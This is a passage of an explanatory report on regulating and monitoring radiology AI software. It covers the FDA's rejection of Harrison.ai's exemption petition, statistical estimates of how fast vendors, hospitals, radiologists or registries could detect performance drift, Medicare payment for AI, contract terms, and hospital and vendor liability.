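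These applicants all obtained clearance eventually, so the review made them supply or correct something first. That is fairly good evidence that experienced vendors still submit testing that falls short of the FDA's standards. It is weaker evidence that patients would have been harmed, because the FDA can hold an application over a badly designed study of a good tool as well as over a bad tool. Carey does not distinguish between these two reasons.

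The FDA also objected that vendors would assess the risk of their own products and decide how much monitoring that risk justified, while the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate individual plans. One vendor could have promised to audit thousands of scans and another to read its complaints once a year, and the FDA would have had no routine opportunity to reject the weaker plan. The FDA wrote that letting vendors choose the remedy in place of a review was "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health".

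Harrison.ai had also argued that there were few reports of harm from these types of device. The FDA replied that performance failures such as false positives can put patients at risk without being recorded as adverse events. It added that its own reviews may have kept reports and recalls low, in which case a good safety record under the current system is weak evidence of what would happen without it (Aguilar). For updates to existing products, the agency recommended PCCPs, which already let vendors make changes that the FDA has authorised in advance.

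### When the reader can't know the answer

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice if the software's performance worsened. It wrote that nobody may know whether the radiologist and the software are both right about a single patient until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

The FDA's example was screening mammography. Suppose the software marks a small cluster of calcium deposits and the radiologist agrees that it looks suspicious. The image alone can't show whether the woman has cancer, and according to the FDA, a doctor can't definitively tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy. A radiologist who pressed "agree" would be recording only that they also found the cluster suspicious.

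The National Center for Health Research, a think tank that evaluates medical products, had made a similar objection in its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026). It considered visual examination irrelevant to these devices and thought that many patients could be harmed before routine testing revealed a problem.

The legal test covers only changes that a vendor makes to its device, such as a new version of the model. But the FDA's reasoning also applies to drift, because a radiologist who can't tell that a new version is worse is no more likely to notice that an old version has become worse since the hospital replaced its scanner.

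It applies more strongly to some tools than to others. Harrison.ai's claim is partly true for obvious false alarms, such as an ECG lead mistaken for disease, but not for faint bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist miss. Even when errors are obvious, a radiologist who recognises each one may not notice that they have become more frequent.

### What later outcomes can still reveal

The FDA's argument is a serious problem for any plan that relies on users to judge each result as they read, but much less of a problem for audits that wait until the correct answer is known.

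In a hypothetical breast clinic, 30 of every 100 women who have a biopsy after the radiologist agrees with the software's mark turn out to have cancer. After a faulty software update, only 20 do. The marks look as convincing to the radiologist as before, so a feedback button would show no change. Biopsy results would show the drop, but only if someone collected them. By the approximation used earlier, the clinic would need about 290 biopsies from before the update and 290 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An average Norwegian breast centre recalls about 490 women a year. Even if all of them had a biopsy, which they don't, collecting 290 after the update would take about seven months.

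Biopsies would not reveal cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed, which take longer to come to light.

Outcome data can show that software doesn't help, but the evidence may arrive only after the software is in widespread use. This happened with older programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which many American clinics used long before today's AI. The National Center for Health Research cites a large study of digital mammograms in which these programs improved neither sensitivity nor specificity, and some radiologists became less sensitive with them. Earlier research had found more recalls and false positives without a clear reduction in deaths. Radiologists had used the programs every day, but researchers needed cancer outcomes from many women to establish that the programs weren't helping.

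An outcome audit could not have made the petition succeed, because the legal test is whether users would detect a change before it causes harm. An audit of confirmed diagnoses almost always finds a problem only after it has harmed some patients. Such an audit is still worth doing for a tool already in use, since it limits how many more patients are affected, but it can't replace a review that might have kept a bad tool off the market.

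The same reasoning shows a limit of Assess-AI, the registry that ACR wanted to make compulsory. It uses the radiologist's report as a stand-in for the correct diagnosis, so for mammograms it would mostly record whether the radiologist and the software found the same things suspicious. Collecting biopsy results and later diagnoses as well would better address the FDA's objection.

### Harrison.ai's reply

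Harrison.ai responded that its petition had "put the innovation gap on the public record". It claimed the 48 people and organisations who commented broadly agreed that the gap is real and that patients lose out because of it. This is hard to reconcile with the comments of opponents such as the Coalition for Health AI, which said the current framework was working.

The company also used the FDA's figure on holds against the agency, arguing that if every application is put on hold, the evidence requirements themselves deserve a closer look. It said that performance testing was the reason "in most cases", while Carey's version said it was the reason in every case. The figure can't settle the dispute, because strict but sensible requirements and needlessly difficult ones could both lead to a hold on every application.

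Harrison.ai says PCCPs don't solve its main problem, which is the evidence the FDA requires for products that look for many findings at once. It wants the agency to accept more data from other countries and to rely mainly on studies that test the software alone. Vendors may now have to run studies in which several radiologists read the same scans with and without the AI. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company calls these studies costly and often unrepresentative of real practice, and says testing the software alone can be enough because clinicians routinely verify what the AI recommends.

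Trading review before sale for monitoring after it again assumes that users will catch the errors. A study with radiologists is one of the few ways to find out before sale whether they do. But the idea has some support outside the industry. The ACR suggested something similar for exempt tools, provided their main users could interpret the images without help.

The company also wants the FDA to count time saved as a clinical benefit. If the agency did so, it would be fair to subtract the time hospitals spend checking the tool, which studies of reading speed usually leave out. The company says the FDA does not systematically track how often vendors remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback, and suggests that it should. A count would help test the company's argument by giving a better idea of how much the review restricts what American radiologists can use.

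The FDA rejected the whole exchange, so it did not adopt the proposed monitoring either. Vendors still have to obtain clearance, but the petition led to no new duty to write a monitoring plan or make results exportable. ACR's registry condition had applied only to exempt products.

Harrison.ai still uses the ordinary routes. In November 2026 it announced that its report-drafting software had received the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which gives a vendor closer contact with the agency during development but does not allow it to sell the product (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). In a pilot study, the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. The company also said it had processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no reported serious incidents, though by the FDA's reasoning in April, such a record is weak evidence of accuracy.

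## Who is best placed to do each part of the work, and who should pay?

Monitoring involves several jobs that can be split between parties. Someone has to record the tool's results, find out what the right answers were, compare the two, investigate anything odd, repair the tool or switch it off, report any harm, and pay for the work. The hospital is best placed to do most of this because it holds the patients' records and can stop using the tool. But it can't repair the tool, and many small hospitals have nobody to do the rest.

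### What each party brings

| | Vendor | Health system | Individual radiologist | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Raw scores, version history and logs from many sites | Reports, later diagnoses and scanner records | The image being read | AI results and reports from member sites |
| Power to fix | Can change the model | Can suspend the tool or reroute scans | Can overrule one result | Can only warn |
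| Incentive | Wants to keep customers, but loses by finding its own faults | Wants to avoid harm and lawsuits, but also the cost of looking | Wants to protect patients and finish the worklist | Wants a good reputation and more members |
| Capacity | Has engineers, but few independent readers | Varies enormously | Has the least spare time | Has analysts, but nobody on site |
| Duty to the patient | Mostly through device and product law | Direct | Direct | Usually none |

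The vendor and the hospital share the job of recording results. The vendor's software has to export each result with the model version, and the hospital has to store the exports somewhere it can search. In February 2026 ACR told the US health department that AI software connects so poorly with hospital systems that monitoring is "cumbersome and costly". It asked the department to promote a standard format for AI results, version numbers and device details. Without a standard format, a hospital with ten tools may need ten connections to monitor them.

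The hospital has to establish what the scans show, with its radiologists judging the doubtful cases. Blind rereading may be difficult in a small department, because the colleague asked to reread a scan may already have seen it, so readers from another hospital would be a better choice.

Anyone competent who has the data can do the analysis. A registry is best placed to do it, because it can compare sites and has no product of its own to defend. Whoever does the analysis should set the alarm threshold before seeing the results.

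The hospital should usually investigate first, because many faults come from relabelled images or changed scanner settings. If the images reach the tool correctly and the results are still bad, the vendor has to take over.

Different parties should be responsible for repairing a tool and for switching it off. Only the vendor can retrain the model or change its threshold, but it may lose income whenever a customer stops using the product. The hospital should therefore be able to suspend a tool without the vendor's agreement. A radiologist can ignore a result for one patient, but usually can't turn the tool off for colleagues.

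Reporting harm requires linking a wrong result to what happened to the patient, and the hospital is best able to do that. The vendor should then tell its other customers about the problem, because it knows who they are.

### A small hospital upgrades its scanner

Suppose a hospital does 3,000 head CTs a year and, as in the Medica audit, 8.5% of the patients have a bleed, or about 21 a month. A scanner upgrade then cuts the haemorrhage tool's sensitivity from 86% to 70%, so the tool misses about six bleeds a month instead of three. Radiologists still find most of the bleeds the tool misses, but later.

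The table estimates how long each arrangement would need for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that the old performance is well known, that radiologists catch every bleed the tool misses, and that software reads their reports correctly. Real delays would be longer.

| Who is watching, and with what | Time to notice | Extra bleeds missed by the tool at this hospital | Who can act |
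|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, using this hospital's flags | 15 months | 50 | Vendor can repair, once it has examples |
| Vendor, using flags from 20 such hospitals with the same upgrade | 3 weeks | 2 or 3 | Vendor can repair and warn all 20 |
| Hospital, comparing results with reports | 7 weeks | 6 | Hospital can suspend the tool |
| Radiologists, who report one miss in five | 11 months | 36 | Radiologists can distrust the tool and complain |
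| Registry, using this hospital's data | 7 weeks | 6 | Hospital can suspend the tool, if someone reads the warning |
| Registry, using data from 20 such hospitals with the same upgrade | 3 days | Fewer than 1 | Each hospital can suspend the tool |

The vendor is slow to detect a problem on its own because the share of scans flagged falls only from 12.5% to 11.2%, and it needs about 3,700 scans to distinguish that drop from chance. The hospital needs only 36 confirmed bleeds. If the vendor also had the radiology reports, it would be as fast as the hospital, so access to the reports matters more here than who does the analysis.

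The best argument for giving the job to the vendor is that it can pool many hospitals' logs. If those logs record the scanner's software version, one analyst might find the fault for every customer. The vendor also has the raw scores, which may shift visibly well before the share of scans flagged does. But the vendor would be judging its own product. If flags fall for unclear reasons, it can always suggest that the hospital is seeing fewer bleeds, and a small hospital may have no way to contradict it.

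Hospital monitoring works well if somebody is there to do it. The seven-week figure depends on someone checking the comparison as soon as the 36th bleed arrives. If the hospital checks once a year, the fault could last for most of that year. Andrew Menard, who directs radiology strategy at Johns Hopkins, said that academic centres generally have the people to monitor AI and that "the real risk is what happens in smaller places" (quoted in *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, a Forbes article reposted by Rad AI, a radiology software vendor).

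Radiologists might be the first to notice a problem if one miss is bad enough. A reader who finds a large, obvious bleed in an unflagged scan the day after an upgrade could easily guess the cause. Ordinary misses are less help because, shared among five radiologists, the rise is from roughly one miss every seven weeks each to one every three or four. Lauren Nicola, a radiologist who runs a practice and is chief medical officer of the AI vendor RevealDx, said in the same article that radiologists don't have the time or resources to act as regulators.

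A registry that pools data from 20 hospitals is by far the fastest option, and could warn a hospital that hasn't upgraded yet. But it depends on members to send data promptly and record the scanner version, and it has no staff on site. If the small hospital has no one to run its own comparison, it may well have no one to read the registry's dashboard either. A registry that charges for membership also has a financial reason to argue that every hospital needs one.

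The hospital knows the date of the upgrade, so it can do less work by putting the tool back into shadow mode that day and comparing its results with the reports for seven weeks. Patients whose scans the tool would have moved up the queue lose that benefit during those weeks. But nobody has to detect the fault from a chart, and the only statistical work is counting misses among 36 bleeds. This works only if whoever books the scanner upgrade tells whoever is responsible for the AI. *From Adoption to Governance in Radiology*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Diagnostic Imaging, recommends that clinical, technical, security and operational staff share ownership of AI for much the same reason. But when ownership is shared, everyone may assume someone else is checking, so one person still needs to be responsible for the checks.

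### What ACR asked Washington to pay for

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has asked the US government several times to pay for work with AI. In October 2025, ACR told the White House science office that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, should pay clinicians for the time they spend validating AI results and using them in a patient's care. ACR said Medicare should also make a second kind of payment to cover a practice's costs, including governance, staff training and continuous monitoring.

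The ACR argued that the money for clinicians could not come from the existing budget. Medicare's physician fee schedule is budget neutral, so paying radiologists to check AI under the current rules would reduce payments to other doctors and to radiologists for reading scans. New money would probably require an act of Congress, which makes this the hardest part of the proposal to achieve.

In February 2026 the ACR suggested that Medicare tie payment to measurable improvements in quality, efficiency or outcomes. Medicare usually treats AI as an office expense or bundles it into the price of a scan, so a hospital gets the same amount whether or not the tool works. Paying for results would give hospitals a financial reason to measure them. It would also give hospitals and vendors a reason to choose measures that make the tools look good, so someone independent would have to check the figures.

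The same letter asked the department to require sites to monitor their AI in proportion to its risk. ACR is developing an accreditation programme for AI, like the existing ones for mammography and other imaging. Accreditation can strongly influence sites when payment depends on it, as it does for Medicare patients who have CT or MRI scans outside hospitals. Accreditation for AI would make monitoring a routine operating cost, like servicing the scanner. ACR, which already accredits imaging sites, would also earn fees from it.

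### What Medicare has decided so far

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has done more about paying for AI software than about paying to monitor it. In July 2026 it proposed a category for hospital outpatients called "Software as a Medical Service", which covers software that analyses patient data to support clinical decisions. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), CMS named 36 billing codes and proposed to move 21 of them into temporary payment groups at close to their 2026 rates. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* explains that a new label on these codes would allow separate payment and let CMS track the claims.

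In its August reply, *ACR CY2027 HOPPS PR Comment Letter* (2026), the American College of Radiology supported the category and wanted stable rates, but did not ask CMS to pay for monitoring. It asked for a separate "cost center" for AI in hospital accounts because CMS estimates costs by multiplying what a hospital charges by a ratio for the department concerned. If a hospital charges $500 for an AI analysis and the ratio for its CT department is 0.05, CMS puts the cost at $25, even if the hospital paid the vendor $100.

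A separate cost center could eventually help pay for monitoring, if hospitals recorded their monitoring hours there. But the college wanted to limit it to software that does something physicians are not already paid to do, and it warned CMS against paying twice for functions that are part of reading a scan. Medicare already pays radiologists to look for bleeds on a head CT. By that reasoning, the hospital in the example would probably get no separate payment for its haemorrhage tool, and so nothing for monitoring it. The college's caution about double billing is sensible, but the limit would exclude some of the tools that most need checking.

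CMS released its final outpatient rule on 4 November 2026. National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) does not list software among the rule's key developments, so hospitals should check the rule itself before budgeting for separate software payments. The rule lowers payments for certain scans without contrast at some off-campus hospital departments, which leaves the affected hospitals with less imaging income to fund an audit. Rural hospitals that are the only one in their area are exempt.

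The American College of Radiology's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* reports that Medicare has approved a temporary add-on payment of up to $137.53 per inpatient case for a specific CT triage tool in the 2027 fiscal year. The payment helps cover the price of the tool. Hospitals receive it for using the tool, whether or not anyone checks the tool's performance.

CMS has meanwhile begun to keep some of the savings expected from technology. From January 2026 it cut the value it assigns to physicians' work by 2.5% for most services that aren't billed by time, because it expects better workflow and technology to make that work more efficient, according to Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025). A 3.26% rise in the dollar rate applied to those values more than offset the cut for most clinicians that year, but much of that rise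 came from a one-year increase.

ACR's February letter disputes the premise for AI, saying that in the short term AI often adds to radiologists' work because they have to review and validate the results. In the studies of reading time described earlier, some tools saved time and others added to it, so the studies don't fully support either side. But AI alone could hardly justify a cut of that size. If it assists with only about 1% of diagnostic tasks, as Harrison.ai claims, saving 15% of the time on each would reduce radiologists' total work by less than 0.2%. CMS also had other sources of efficiency in mind. Still, a department that plans to fund audits from saved time should know that Medicare has already lowered its prices on the assumption that some time is saved.

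### Other ways to fund the work

Paying per scan favours large hospitals over small ones, because a check takes about as long at either. At an assumed $200 an hour, an automated check that takes 11 to 12 hours of work costs about $2,300. If each hospital does one check a year, that is 77 cents a scan for a hospital that does 3,000 head CTs a year and 8 cents for one that does 30,000. An insurer that paid 25 cents a scan would cover a third of the small hospital's cost and pay the large hospital more than three times its cost. A flat annual payment to each site that does the check would fit the costs better.

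A hospital can also buy monitoring as part of the software licence. It can then see the cost of monitoring when it compares products, and a vendor with many customers can spread the cost of its engineers. But the ACR already complains that some vendors charge prohibitive prices, which take too much of the fee meant to cover the cost of a scan. The licence fee could fund an outside reviewer whom the hospital chooses, so that the vendor doesn't judge its own product.

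Vendors that give hospitals discounts or fees for feedback are paying for something they need. They should pay for each completed review of a case that someone else selected at random, not for each click. US hospitals would need legal advice, because federal law bars payments meant to induce purchases that Medicare will fund. A fee that reflects the value of the work is easier to defend than a discount that grows with use.

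Protected time is probably the simplest arrangement for a hospital that has enough staff. Automated checks of three tools every quarter take about 138 hours of staff time a year, or roughly half a day a week. The hospital can put this in one radiologist's job plan and give part of the work to an analyst. But it has to keep those hours free of worklist duties, and anyone normally paid by the scan has to be paid a salary for them.

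Small hospitals could share a team. An article reposted by Rad AI quotes Brenton Hill of the Coalition for Health AI as saying that safety nets have to "work for small hospitals, not just the biggest systems", and that the coalition's health-provider members see shared governance as critical. If eight hospitals each do 3,000 head CTs a year and use the same tool, one analyst can check all 24,000 scans with one set of software. The team has to break the results down by hospital and scanner, because a drop in sensitivity from 86% to 70% at one of the eight lowers the combined figure by just two points.

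Public grants are a good way to pay for connections, software and training, which cost most at the start. They are less suited to permanent work, because the tool keeps running after the grant ends. The ACR wants federal agencies to recognise its ARCH-AI programme as best practice when they award grants. That would direct money to hospitals that promise to monitor, but a small hospital might need the grant before it could meet the programme's conditions.

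### What the contract can settle

A hospital can use the contract to assign much of the monitoring work and its cost before it installs the tool. Regulation leaves many gaps. ACR says, for example, that there are no established standards for who handles model updates, logs and incidents when the AI is not a medical device, as with some software inside electronic health records.

In October 2026 the US federal office that certifies health record software stopped requiring developers to disclose information about decision-support tools and manage the tools' risks. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, FDA rules and anti-discrimination law. The certification rules never covered most radiology AI, because it isn't built into the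 health record, so radiology departments have always had to negotiate disclosure and risk management themselves.

The hospital and vendor should negotiate data access first. The hospital needs to be able to export every result with its time, model version and raw score. It also needs a record of scans the tool received but failed to process. It should be able to keep these data after the contract ends, because an injury may be discovered years later. The vendor needs enough images and reports to investigate errors, and the contract should say who removes patients' details and how quickly.

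The parties also need to agree on a specific threshold for action. For the hospital in the example, the contract could require an investigation if the tool misses nine or more of 36 consecutive bleeds. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, this rule has about an 80% chance of detecting the fall in the first batch. If sensitivity is still 86%, the rule has about a 6% chance of being triggered in any batch. The hospital sees about seven batches a year, so it would have at least one false alarm in roughly one year out of three. That is acceptable if an alarm starts a joint investigation within a few days, but it would be unfair if an alarm led straight to a refund.

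The vendor should warn the hospital before it changes the model, and soon after it learns of a similar fault elsewhere. The hospital should tell the vendor before it upgrades a scanner or changes an imaging protocol. A vendor may reasonably want a clause that excuses it if the hospital forgets, as long as the clause doesn't cover faults unrelated to the change.

Finally, the hospital should have the right to suspend the tool immediately, on its own judgment and without a penalty. ACR says vendors charge for many tools per patient or per use, so suspension stops the vendor's income and gives it a reason to fix the problem quickly. Under a fixed annual licence, the hospital keeps paying for a tool it has switched off unless the contract suspends the fee too. Small hospitals have little bargaining power over these terms, and a model contract from a regional group or professional body would help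 them more than advice to negotiate well.

### If a patient sues

Few courts, if any, have had to decide whether a hospital is liable for failing to monitor radiology AI. Lawyers would probably argue from older cases about hospitals and equipment.

In the United States, a patient who sues a hospital for negligence generally has to prove that the hospital owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused an injury as a result. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a hospital must use reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate facilities and equipment. In Pennsylvania, the patient also has to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem that caused the harm. Other states' rules differ.

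A hospital's failure to monitor its AI matters when deciding whether it "should have known" about a problem. The hospital could reply that few others monitor theirs either. Courts give professional custom a lot of weight in medical cases, but following it isn't always a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though there was no general custom of carrying them. Radios were cheap and obviously useful. A patient's lawyer could make a similar argument for a weekly count of how many scans reached the tool, but it would be harder to argue for a blind audit that takes dozens of hours.

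Professional guidance may gradually lead courts to expect more. Diagnostic Imaging reports that ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved their first practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. ACR's practice parameters normally include a statement that they are not meant to set a legal standard of care, but lawyers can still ask a hospital why it didn't follow one.

A hospital that monitored and then ignored the result is probably in a worse legal position. If its dashboard showed nine misses among 36 bleeds in March and the tool was still running in September, the patient has evidence that the hospital knew about the problem. State laws protect some quality-review records from use in lawsuits, but the protection varies and may not cover a routine dashboard or data sent to a vendor. This might lead a cautious administrator to avoid monitoring, which is bad for patients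 and a weak legal strategy if the hospital should have known about the problem anyway. The hospital would be wiser to record what it did about each alarm, including why it decided that some were false.

Many claims could fail because the patient can't prove causation. With a triage tool, the patient has to show that an earlier reading would have led to a better outcome. Records of when the scan arrived and when the radiologist opened it would be important evidence. If the radiologist also missed the bleed, the claim may be mainly against the radiologist. ACR told the White House that licensed users should take responsibility for medical practice that combines people and AI. It also asked federal agencies to address liability where they can, but it didn't propose how to divide liability between the radiologist, the hospital and the vendor.

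The vendor can also be sued. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to bring state-law claims over the design of a device that reached the market through the 510(k) route. A vendor might respond that the hospital changed its scanner and ignored the instructions, which is another reason to record who told whom about the upgrade. The contract may say whether the hospital or the vendor pays the other's losses, but it can't remove the patient's right to sue.

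A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a vendor can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, while it controls the software. Each country's courts still decide whether a hospital was negligent in failing to check the software.
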